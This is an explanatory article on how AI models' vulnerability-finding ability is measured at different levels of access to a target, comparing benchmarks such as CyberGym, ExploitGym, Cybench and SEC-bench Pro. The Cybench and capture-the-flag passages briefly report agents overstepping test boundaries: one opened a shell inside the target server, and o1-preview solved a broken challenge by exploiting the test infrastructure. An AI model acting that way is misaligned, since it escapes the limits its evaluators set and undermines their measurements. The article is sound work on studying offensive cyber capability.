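# Grading AI vulnerability discovery by how much access the model has to the target

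## What vulnerability tests measure and what the tester can see

Vulnerability discovery is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use. Security researchers have long done this by hand and with automated tools, and AI models now do it too. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups test how well each new model does it, partly to judge how much harm people could do by misusing the model.

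Those tests differ in how much of the software the model can see. In some, the model receives the source code, the text that the programmers wrote. In others, it receives only the compiled program, the file that a computer runs, or only a network connection to a running system. An evaluator could treat these levels of access as separate grades of ability, each of which a model can pass or fail, or as different conditions for measuring one skill. The choice matters to anyone who reads a test score as a warning, because an attacker often cannot choose how much of a target to see.

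### Finding a flaw and using it

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability on its reference page *Vulnerability* as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implied security policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for US federal agencies, lists more than a dozen other definitions in its glossary entry for *vulnerability*. Most of them describe a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger.

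Besides mistakes in code, CERT/CC lists configuration, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment as causes of vulnerabilities. A sound program is also vulnerable if an administrator sets it up badly, and reading its code may not reveal the problem.

Discovery means finding a vulnerability. Exploitation means turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, for instance by making the program run an intruder's commands. An attacker needs both, but a model can be better at one than the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks for its analysis *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of these benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, measured exploitation. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still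 left the best models clear room to improve. Instead, it used counts of newly published vulnerabilities, which rise with spending as well as skill.

Two more terms describe who knows about a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, who have had no days to fix it. An N-day is public and usually has a patch, but it survives on systems that nobody has updated. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports an analysis in which N-days made up more than 80% of the exploited vulnerabilities tracked over four years. In the same analysis, the average time from public disclosure to observed exploitation fell from 745 days to 44 in about five years.

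Benchmark reports use "zero-day" more loosely. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a test of web applications, in what it calls a zero-day configuration. According to Epoch AI, the model gets neither source code nor a description of the flaw in this configuration. The model has to search as if the flaw were unknown, but the flaws are already known, so it may have read about them in training, a problem evaluators call contamination.

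### What compiling removes

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, partly for other programmers to read. They name each variable after what it holds, sort data into types (a whole number, a piece of text, a customer record) and leave comments to explain the difficult parts. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into machine instructions. The result, called the compiled binary, is often all that a software company gives its customers.

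Compilation removes most of the explanatory material in source code because the processor doesn't need it. *SoK* (2026), a study of how reliably language models recover source code, describes compilation as a destructive, one-way process that strips out meaningful variable names, custom data structures, class hierarchies and the familiar shapes of loops and branches. To make programs faster, compilers may also copy a small function into every place that uses it, write out the rounds of a loop one after another, or delete code that has no effect. Many different source texts can compile to the same binary, so nobody can recover the original with certainty.

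Types are ambiguous in the same way. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on recovering source code with neural networks, points out that different types can produce identical machine code. For example, a record of two whole numbers and a list of two whole numbers can look the same once compiled.

Some binaries keep a symbol table, which lists the names and addresses of functions and global variables. Stripping a binary removes this table. *SK2Decompile* (2025) calls stripping standard practice and gives an example from a piece of database software. Before stripping, an analyst could guess what a function did from its name, "deadlock_search". Afterwards, the analysis tool could show only labels such as "sub_100390", which it generated from the function's address in memory.

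A decompiler is a tool that turns machine code into something resembling C. According to *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026), a conventional decompiler leaves visible gaps in its output, with placeholder types, synthetic names, and control flow that jumps from place to place. The analyst has to work out what the code means. Determining what a program does from its binary is called reverse engineering.

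### Agents, oracles and scores

A language model on its own takes in and returns text, so to search for vulnerabilities it normally works as an agent. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on such agents and describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, picks an action such as running a scanner, carries it out, and reasons about the result before picking the next action. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, instructions and loop. Nie and colleagues found that researchers use "agent" inconsistently, for anything from a single model with a tool to a team of models with separate roles. They also note that the range of available actions largely determines which security tasks an agent can attempt. A test therefore measures the model and its scaffold together.

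The evaluator then needs a way to tell a real finding from a plausible but false one. An automatic check that does this is called an oracle. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, uses crashes as its oracle. The model reads a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the original program but not the patched version, which links the crash to what the patch fixed. The score is still inexact. Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague and adjusted its scale to account for them. Without an oracle, somebody has to check each report by hand. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, checked reports on their code from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, they confirmed one low-severity vulnerability and rejected four other reports as false.

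Scores also depend on the number of tries. Pass@k is the rate of success within k attempts: a task counts as solved if at least one of the k attempts works. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, its pass@1 is 10%, its pass@8 is 57% and its pass@12 is 72%. This conversion between values of k fails when tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 10%, but its pass@12 is still 10%. This matters in practice because the benchmarks Epoch AI collected use different values of k. Most report pass@1, but a test on smart contracts (small programs that run on a blockchain) used pass@8, and OpenAI reported pass@12 for a set of security puzzles.

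### Three levels of access

The target is the program or system the model searches for vulnerabilities. The access level is what the model may read of the target and how the model may interact with it. Hints about the flaw itself, such as its type, are not part of the access level.

| Access level | What the model can read | How it can interact with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Source-available auditing | The source code | Usually by running a copy of its own |
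| Binary-only reverse engineering | The compiled program, without source code | Usually by running a copy of its own |
| Remote black-box probing | Neither source nor binary, only what the system sends back | Through the system's network interface alone |

An invented example illustrates the difference. A hotel runs a program that lets visitors sign its guest book over the network. The program stores each name in a space with room for 32 characters. It checks the name's length first, but the programmer set the limit at 64 by mistake. A name of 50 characters passes the check, and the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to that space in memory. Security researchers call this a buffer overflow.

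A tester with the source code can read the faulty check. One line reserves 32 characters for a guest name, and another line, perhaps in a different file, rejects only guest names longer than 64. The names in the code show what both numbers refer to, but it is hard to notice the mismatch among thousands of correct lines.

In a stripped binary, the labels are gone. An instruction compares a value with 64 and the program branches on the result, but nothing marks the value as a length or the data as a name. The number 32 may not appear at all, since the size of the space can show up only as a distance between two positions in memory. A model must first work out what the program measures, then where the data goes, and then how much fits there, before it can see the same mistake that a reader of the source would see.

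A tester outside the program sees only its replies. A name of ordinary length gets a thank-you message, and an extremely long one gets an error. For lengths in between, the program might crash, send back something garbled, or carry on normally, depending on what lay next to the name in memory. If a 50-character name gets the usual thank-you, the tester can't tell from that reply alone whether this is the faulty guest book or a correct one with room for 64 characters.

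The available oracle changes too. On a private copy, a tool can monitor memory and raise an alarm as soon as the program writes outside the space for the name, even if the program keeps running normally. A remote tester has no such alarm. In a benchmark, the evaluator may have one because they control the machine running the target, but the model cannot consult it unless the test allows it.

For the program itself, the levels of access are nested. A tester with the source can in principle compile it, and one with the binary can usually run it and connect to it over a network. But the hotel's installation also includes settings, stored data and other software, none of which has to be in the guest book's source code. A connection to the real system may reveal some of this.

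### White-box, grey-box and black-box testing

Security professionals had terms for differences in access long before language models. The terms come from software testing and are common in penetration testing, in which evaluators imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's defences. The terms have no single agreed meaning, even within NIST.

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a NIST publication (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), defines white-box, black-box and grey-box techniques by the material under test. White-box techniques analyse an application's source code. Black-box techniques test the binary executable without knowledge of the source. Grey-box testing combines the two. "Black-box" in this sense comes close to binary-only reverse engineering, and a footnote adds that black-box techniques may not be applicable to analysing the code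 of many web applications, because these have no compiled binary. Source-available auditing usually includes a copy of the software that runs, so it is often closer to the guide's grey box than to its white box.

NIST's glossary instead classifies tests by what the tester knows. One of its definitions of *black box testing* assumes no knowledge of the target's internal structure. Grey-box testing, which appears under *focused testing*, assumes some knowledge, and *White Box Testing* assumes explicit and substantial knowledge. A tester who has design documents but no code or binary would be a grey-box tester under the glossary but would fit none of the 2008 guide's categories. The glossary's second definition of black-box testing is examining what an application does "without peering into its internal structures or workings". Reverse engineering involves peering into the workings, so the same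 job can count as black-box under the guide but not under this definition.

The guide covers remote work under "external testing", a term Scarfone and colleagues use for tests from outside an organisation's security perimeter, usually with the view that an attacker on the internet would have. The term describes the tester's location, so an external tester could still have a copy of the source code. Separately, the guide uses "white hat" and "black hat" testing to describe whether the organisation's IT staff know that a test is under way.

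A report that a model did well in "black-box" conditions can refer to a binary on the model's own machine or to a remote server that the model has seen nothing of. The terms "binary-only reverse engineering" and "remote black-box probing" distinguish the two cases.

### Whether a score carries over

In the 2008 guide, Scarfone and colleagues considered white-box techniques generally more efficient and cost-effective than black-box ones for finding security defects in custom applications. They also warned that white-box techniques cannot detect defects in the interfaces between components, or problems that arise during compilation or from installation settings, so greater access did not make other kinds of test redundant. Their advice was for human assessors, and it does not settle how an AI model's abilities relate to each other.

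Current measurements tend to mix levels of access. Epoch AI's benchmark index includes the smart-contract test, in which the model reads the contract's code, and CVE-Bench as OpenAI runs it, without source code. It also includes cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. A combined score is useful for tracking progress over time, but it cannot show whether a model that improved with source code also improved without it.

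If results at the three access levels rise and fall together, one well-made test might serve for all of them, with some allowance for difficulty. If they don't, a forecast about attacks on remote systems needs evidence from remote systems, and it may be better to treat the levels as separate capability tiers. A model that reads the guest book's source and spots 64 where 32 should be has compared two labelled numbers. It has not had to recover those numbers from a binary, or to suspect a flaw when a remote system returns only a thank-you message.

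## How access differs from hints, tools and goals

Two tests can give a model the same access and still measure different things if only one includes a hint about what kind of flaw to look for. Tests also vary in which tools the model can use, how long it can work, and whether it has to find a flaw or exploit one. Several benchmarks sort their results into grades, but the grades mostly reflect hints, goals or difficulty rather than access. To measure the effect of access, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same.

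### The parts of access

Access has four parts: code the model can read, a running copy that it controls, a running system that someone else controls, and credentials. A test can give the model any mix of these.

The model may be given source code, a binary, or no code to read. Source code sometimes comes with its history, a record of earlier versions that shows when each line changed. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave its agents each project's history up to the version under test. It contains 40 vulnerabilities in 25 open-source systems. Each vulnerability had a bug bounty, a reward that an organisation pays to outsiders who report flaws. The rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485.

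A model with its own running copy of the target can pause the program or crash it repeatedly without anyone noticing. If it also has the source code, it can build modified versions. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) allows all of this for V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It scores the model's work on separate, unmodified copies, so the model can't pass by altering the target.

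Some tests give an agent files to study and a target system that someone else controls. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides source code and binaries, but the agent must attack a separate machine. After a failed attempt, the agent can ask for that machine to be reset to a clean state. A real intruder couldn't request a reset, and a crash could alert the system's owner.

Evaluators also have to enforce the boundary between agent and target. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, first ran the target server in the same environment as the agent. The agent opened a command line inside the server instead of attacking it over the network. The researchers then separated the two so that the agent could reach the server only through network calls.

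Credentials are the accounts and privileges that the model starts with. Lunary, a platform for AI developers in BountyBench, had a flaw that let one user delete another user's project because the code didn't check the user's permission. The agent received the source code, a connection to a running server, and logins for two users. Without a login, it could have noticed the missing check in the code, but it would have struggled to show that the deletion worked. In ExploitGym's tasks on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the agent can already run programs on the machine as a restricted user. An outsider with only a network connection would first have to gain that ability. The three access levels specify the code and the connection but not the credentials, so a test report should state the credentials separately.

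### Hints about the flaw

One way to separate access from hints is to ask whether the information would exist if nobody had found the flaw. Source code, binaries and logins would, so they count as access. Bug reports, patches and inputs that trigger the flaw are hints, because they exist only once someone has found it. A patch is easy to mistake for access because it is also code.

BountyBench varies hints while the agent's access stays the same. With no hint, the agent has to find any of the known flaws in a system. The second level gives it the weakness class, a standard label such as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". The third adds the title of the original bounty report, and the last provides the whole report.

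More information produced much higher scores. A custom agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved 5% of the tasks with no hint and 67.5% with the full report, given up to three attempts at each task. But part of that gap comes from a change in the goal, because the agent receives the report along with a check that defines the exact attack it must carry out and any other details it needs.

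The comparison between giving no hint and naming the weakness class is cleaner. Naming the class raised the eight agents' total bounty earnings from $9,700 to $18,705. Dollar totals are a rough measure, since one large bounty can outweigh many small ones. Zhang, Ji and colleagues point out that fewer than 1,000 weakness classes exist, so an agent could try them all. A larger budget could therefore replace this kind of hint, provided the agent can tell real findings from false ones.

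These models date from 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The gap is still large enough to distort comparisons between access levels. If one test supplies source code and no hint, and another supplies a binary and a bug report, the difference in scores could come from the access or the hint.

### What the model has to produce

Even a test of discovery usually requires more than a description of the flaw. In BountyBench, the agent must write a script that demonstrates it. The evaluator normally counts a success if the script works on the vulnerable version and fails on at least one patched version. It also accepts a script that causes certain kinds of damage, such as making the server unavailable. An agent that finds a genuine flaw missing from the benchmark may therefore receive no credit.

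ExploitBench starts after a bug has been discovered, and gives the agent V8's source code, several compiled versions, a short description of the bug, and the patch. Lee and Brumley then grade how far the agent gets on a ladder of 16 capabilities in five groups. The agent first reaches the faulty code (two capabilities) and makes the program misbehave or crash (three). It then gains limited control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain attacks (four), and extends that control beyond the sandbox (five). Finally, it takes over the program and runs its own code (two).

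Lee and Brumley call these groups tiers, but all five involve the same access and hints. They describe the lowest tier as mostly an exercise in reading the patch. In their tests, published in May 2026, eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took control of the program, and only on one bug. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs. *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, a November 2026 paper on long exploitation tasks, still uses the tiers and reports how often agents reach the top two.

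ExploitGym also measures exploitation, on a larger set of 898 tasks: 520 on ordinary programs, 185 on V8 and 193 on the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the binaries, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default. To succeed, the agent must run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret from the target machine.

A second AI agent then checks whether the attack used the intended flaw. An agent that finds and exploits a different, easier flaw in the same program fails the task. This rule ensures that the score measures exploitation rather than discovery, but a successful discovery can therefore count against the model. With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%).

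### Tools, budgets and safeguards

The scaffold can change a score as much as a hint does. BountyBench tested OpenAI's o3 model with the same access in two scaffolds, OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI and the researchers' own. Without hints, o3 found flaws in 12.5% of the tasks in Codex CLI and in none in the researchers' scaffold. It patched 90% of known flaws in Codex CLI and 35% in the researchers' scaffold.

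A tool that helps one model can hinder another. Cybench replaced one-off commands with a terminal that stayed open between steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. With 40 tasks, those changes amount to one extra success and three extra failures. They are weak evidence about either model, but they suggest that no single scaffold is neutral between models.

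Evaluators disagree about how to limit effort. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley argue that a cost limit penalises expensive models and a time limit penalises models whose providers respond slowly. They cite an eightfold spread in turns between models under ExploitGym's two-hour limit.

ExploitGym's averages suggest that most of that spread came instead from how long each model kept working. GPT-5.4 made about 444 model calls per task in 104 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.7 made 54 in 14 minutes. Both made roughly four calls a minute, but Opus 4.7 stopped much sooner, and a limit on turns would not have changed that.

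Safety filters also affect scores. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the models' filters disabled. With the standard prompt, OpenAI's default filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts. A low score can therefore reflect a provider's restrictions, and evaluators who want to measure ability need to report whether they removed them.

### Capture-the-flag tests

In a capture-the-flag competition, organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a security puzzle, and contestants submit it to prove that they solved the puzzle. The format suits AI evaluation because a computer can check the answer immediately. However, a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it. Zhang, Perry and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's challenges for its o1-preview model was broken, and that the model completed it by exploiting a weakness in the test's infrastructure.

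Cybench draws its 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) draws 200 from New York University's annual contest. Both use the same six puzzle categories, which are common in competitions.

| Category | Cybench tasks | NYU CTF Bench tasks | What the model typically receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 | 52 | An encrypted file, a script or a server address |
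| Reverse engineering | 6 | 51 | A binary, sometimes with a server |
| Exploitation | 2 | 39 | A server address, often with the binary |
| Web security | 8 | 19 | A server address, with or without source code |
| Forensics | 4 | 15 | Data to examine, such as damaged files or recorded network traffic |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 24 | Anything from a script to a compiled phone app |

The categories describe skills, so they are only a rough guide to access. Reverse engineering comes closest to matching a single access level, because the model normally has a binary and no source code. In forensics, the model examines evidence and often has no target in the usual sense of a program to attack.

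Web tasks can give the agent very different access to the target. In MOTP, a login puzzle in Cybench, the agent receives the website's source code and the address of a running copy, which is identical except that it contains the real flag. In Smug Dino, a web task in NYU CTF Bench, the agent gets an address and no files. An evaluator who groups both under "web" combines auditing with source code and remote black-box probing.

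Puzzle designers also leave clues. The description of Puffin, an exploitation task in NYU CTF Bench, is "Huff, puff, and blow that buffer over", which points to a buffer overflow. Smug Dino's name and description also hint at the type of flaw, and its site has a page with more help for players who identify the server software. Smug Dino therefore resembles a remote attack in the access it gives, but not in the hints.

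Cybench also has a guided mode, in which the agent answers a series of smaller questions on the way to the flag. One question for MOTP is which file contains a particular flaw. This hint helps only if the agent can read the files, so an evaluator couldn't reuse it in a test where the agent has only a network connection.

### Grades of expertise

Designers of capture-the-flag tests usually grade the puzzles by how hard they are for people. Cybench uses the time the first human team took to solve each puzzle, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, none of the eight models tested on it solved a puzzle without guidance if the first team had taken more than 11 minutes. NYU CTF Bench keeps the points that the puzzle designers assigned by judgement for the competition.

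The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, grades tasks by level of expertise. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice tasks correspond to less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically to ten years or more. AISI also estimates how long an expert would need for each task.

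Models have moved up these difficulty levels quickly. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, when a model first completed an expert task. In 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This 2.8-point gap deserves caution, because Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* gives 73% for Mythos Preview in an earlier AISI evaluation, 4.4 points above its later score.

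Self-contained puzzles now leave limited room to measure progress. Wang and colleagues noted in May 2026 that leading models already did well on many existing cyber benchmarks. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models, with safeguards disabled, solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run.

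None of these grades specifies the model's access to the target. AISI's suite has 95 tasks and covers subjects including web exploitation and cryptography. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* lists reverse engineering and exploit development among the subjects of the advanced tasks. An expert task may be hard because the model lacks the source code, or because the flaw is subtle even with the source code.

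### What one percentage hides

Suppose a suite has 60 tasks with source code, 30 with only a binary and 10 with only a network address. One model solves 54 of the source tasks, 15 of the binary tasks and none of the network tasks. Another solves 36, 24 and 9. Both score 69% overall, but only the second has shown any ability to attack a remote system.

In the early NYU CTF Bench results, for example, the success rates by category that Shao and colleagues published imply that GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 each solved 8 of the 200 tasks, or 4%. GPT-3.5 solved three reverse engineering tasks and one cryptography task, while Claude 3 solved two reverse engineering tasks and three cryptography tasks. Neither solved any of the 19 web tasks.

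That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a 4% chance of solving each task would still fail all 19 web tasks about 46% of the time. Splitting a score by access is useful only if each group has enough tasks, and few suites were large enough to show differences between such weak models.

An overall score can also hide differences when access stays the same. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved more tasks than GPT-5.5 in total, but on the Linux kernel GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 12. Evaluators who want to isolate access would need to give the same model the same flaws, with the same hints, tools and goal, and change only what it can read or reach. The published tests differ in several of these conditions at once:

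| Test | What the model receives | What it must produce | What the grades track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Files, a server address or both, depending on the puzzle | A flag | Time that the first human team needed |
| NYU CTF Bench | Files, a server address or both, depending on the puzzle | A flag | Points for difficulty |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Self-contained targets that vary by task | Usually a flag | Human expertise |
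| BountyBench | Source code, any running servers, and logins where needed | A script that demonstrates a flaw, or a patch | Amount of information about the flaw |
| ExploitBench | Source code, binaries, a bug description and the patch | As much control over V8 as possible | Progress through 16 capabilities |
| ExploitGym | Source code, binaries, a description and a triggering input | A flag, through the intended flaw | Pass or fail, with defences on or off |

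## Auditing software with its source code

Many of the largest tests of AI vulnerability discovery give the model source code, because open-source projects have public code and public records of past flaws and fixes. An evaluator can restore a program to its state before a fix and ask the model to find the flaw.

Attackers often have this access too, since anyone can read open-source code. Some AI companies restrict source-code audits less than other security work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards block certain cybersecurity tasks but let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code.

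### What source code adds

A vulnerability is often a mismatch between what programmers meant and what they wrote. Source code contains evidence of both, since the statements show what the program does and the names and comments suggest what it should do.

With source code, the model can also search the whole code base. A function may be safe on its own and fail only because another file passes it bad data, so an auditor has to follow the data between files. The auditor can start by searching for a name. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had corrected, recognised patterns that tend to cause trouble, and worked out which input would break a piece of code.

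Source code also lets a tester rebuild the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks during compilation that detect memory errors and report the function, file and line of each one. The model can then test a suspected bug instead of just arguing that it exists. *Phase Shift*, an essay on Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's description of a typical run, in which the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis, runs the program to check it, and repeats. It ends by reporting either a bug with a demonstration or no bug.

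### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software automatically, found all of them. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median fix changes seven lines in one file.

In the main task, the agent receives the code from before the fix, a runnable copy, and a short description of the flaw, typically covering its type, cause and approximate location. The agent can see how the program responds to each input and try again. Wang and colleagues count inputs that crash only the old version separately from those that crash the fixed version, which reveal either an incomplete fix or a different flaw.

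The benchmark has four levels. The model can read and run the vulnerable program at every level, so the levels differ mainly in their hints:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The code from before the fix |
| 1 (main task) | The same code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | All of the above, and the crash report from an input that triggers the flaw |
| 3 | All of the above, the patch, and the fixed code |

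In the first tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a scaffold called OpenHands did best, reproducing 11.9% of the flaws. Nine models together reproduced 18.6%, so they were partly solving different tasks. Complicated inputs were a common obstacle. GPT-4.1 solved fewer than 8% of the tasks where the input known to trigger the flaw was longer than 100 bytes. Such tasks made up almost two-thirds of the benchmark.

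Wang and colleagues found that giving GPT-4.1 crash reports and patches greatly improved its results, and that removing the vulnerability description sharply reduced them. At level 0, however, the agent found slightly more flaws in the fixed versions because it was free to look anywhere.

Scores rose quickly. Epoch AI put Opus 4.6 at 74% and judged in June 2026 that the benchmark was "essentially saturated", meaning that the best models had little room to improve. Its correction for vague descriptions lowered the highest achievable score to 95%, but Epoch AI suspected that the true ceiling was lower. The instructions don't make it very clear that the model must use only the described flaw. Anthropic had reported that leading models could crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any crash counted. Some failures may therefore be real crashes from the wrong flaw.

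Saturation at level 1 means that models can turn a description and source code into a crashing input, not that they would find the same flaws unaided. Level 0 comes closer to measuring discovery, but Wang and colleagues considered it too hard to score rigorously at scale because the results of an open-ended search vary so much from run to run. They cite recommendations from research on automated testing to run each experiment 30 times for 24 hours, which would be very expensive with AI agents.

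### SEC-bench Pro

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark, *SEC-bench Pro*, that gives fewer clues and uses larger programs. Its 344 vulnerabilities come from three targets with millions of lines of code each: V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The researchers object that CyberGym's descriptions can name the faulty function, and that an agent can sometimes succeed by altering the input to a small test program instead of auditing the code.

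The agent in SEC-bench Pro receives the source code and a way to run the program with crash detection. It is told which part of the code to audit and what types of vulnerability and error to expect, but it doesn't receive a description of the flaw's cause or an input that triggers it. It has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer, a tool that automatically tries huge numbers of inputs. This task is closer to discovery than CyberGym's main task, but the agent is still told that a flaw exists and roughly where to look.

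| Model | V8 (103 tasks) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux kernel (137) | Total (344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 201 (58%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 134 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 106 (31%) |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 (4%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 (2%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 (1%) |

Given source code, GPT-5.5 solved 77% of the Linux tasks but only 44% of the tasks for SpiderMonkey, a JavaScript engine. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how an agent reaches the flaw. Programs make requests to the kernel through a structured set of commands. To trigger a flaw in a JavaScript engine, the agent must write code that indirectly brings the engine's compiler or memory manager into a particular state. Because scores can differ this much within one access level, comparing access levels on different targets can be misleading.

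The time limit affected the ranking. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. It solved 91% of the Linux tasks it finished, compared with 83% for GPT-5.5. The tasks it finished were probably easier than the rest, so its higher rate doesn't show that it would have won with more time. Lee and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because safeguards blocked newer Claude models in their setup.

The grading method changed the scores even more. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. This rule can reject a correct answer if a closely related bug still crashes the fixed version. Lee and colleagues instead ran each input on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions, had a language model judge whether the crash came from the intended flaw, and checked the results by hand. GPT-5.5 solved 201 tasks by this measure. The same runs would have scored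 110 (32%) under CyberGym's rule and 242 (70%) if every crash in the vulnerable version had counted.

Starting privileges also affected the results. Many of the Linux flaws are serious because an ordinary user can trigger them, but an earlier version of the test ran every input with administrator rights. When Lee and colleagues repeated 73 of GPT-5.5's successes on these flaws as an ordinary user, 49 no longer worked. In the final runs, which enforced ordinary privileges, GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98 tasks involving these flaws.

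### The cost of finding one flaw

In SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 cost $19.23 for each task it solved and Opus 4.6 cost $71.58. These figures include the cost of failed runs, which often used more computation than successful ones. GPT-5.5's failed runs consumed more than twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as its successful runs.

Reports of individual discoveries can give a very different impression. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its emphasis on security. The essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* lists this 27-year-old flaw beside a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic reported that the successful run cost under $50. But the company had made about a thousand runs, for under $20,000 in total, and could not have known beforehand which one would succeed.

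Someone planning a similar search would need the larger figure. If exactly one of the thousand runs found this flaw, a rough estimate of the success rate is 0.1% per run. By the pass@k formula, 100 runs would then have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 1,000 runs about a 63% chance. One success is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

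The way to calculate the cost per flaw also depends on the auditor's goal. An auditor who wants any serious flaw can divide the total cost by the number of serious flaws the runs found, which may give a much lower figure. A price based on a famous success leaves out searches that found little, such as Mythos Preview's audit of curl, so an estimate for a typical program should include them.

### Flaws that don't crash the program

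CyberGym covers mostly memory errors, and SEC-bench Pro relies on crashes and similar alarms. Evaluators favour such flaws because the same check works on almost any program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, which every program should have, from arbitrary properties, which are specific to one program, such as a rule that each voter may vote only once. No general-purpose tool can determine that a particular program should follow such a rule.

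Suppose a hotel's guest book program should accept signatures only from people who have stayed there, but the programmer forgot to check. If a stranger signs, the program stores the name safely and replies with the usual thank-you, so a sanitizer detects no error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this a logic bug, meaning that the software violates an implicit rule about how it should work, known as an invariant.

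In that study, Anthropic's researchers tested four ways for a model to find logic bugs. In agentic code review, the model explores the code and reports suspected violations. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the code obeys its rules and looks for places where the argument fails. The other two methods each combine the model with an established tool. One uses a fuzzer with checks written by the model. The other uses a symbolic execution engine, which treats inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would lead the program to a given point.

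The benchmark contained 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nine came from the database SQLite, eight from an image library and four from two compression tools. The model received the unpatched source code in every trial. It had to infer the invariant in the blind trials, but the researchers supplied it in the informed trials. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded.

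| Method, using Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found blind (of 21) | Bugs found when given the invariant (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution with the model | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with the model | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 in the symbolic execution row overstates the engine's contribution. The model found those bugs while reviewing the source code, and the engine confirmed only two of them. Most of the study's successes therefore came from reading and reasoning about the code, where source access should help most.

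With access to the code but not the invariant, Mythos 5 still missed 10 of the 21 bugs, even using its best method. The invariant may have helped by clarifying intended behaviour that the code left unclear, or by naming the broken rule and so showing the model where to look. The study can't separate these effects, but either way the invariant was a hint that nearly doubled the code review score without any change in access.

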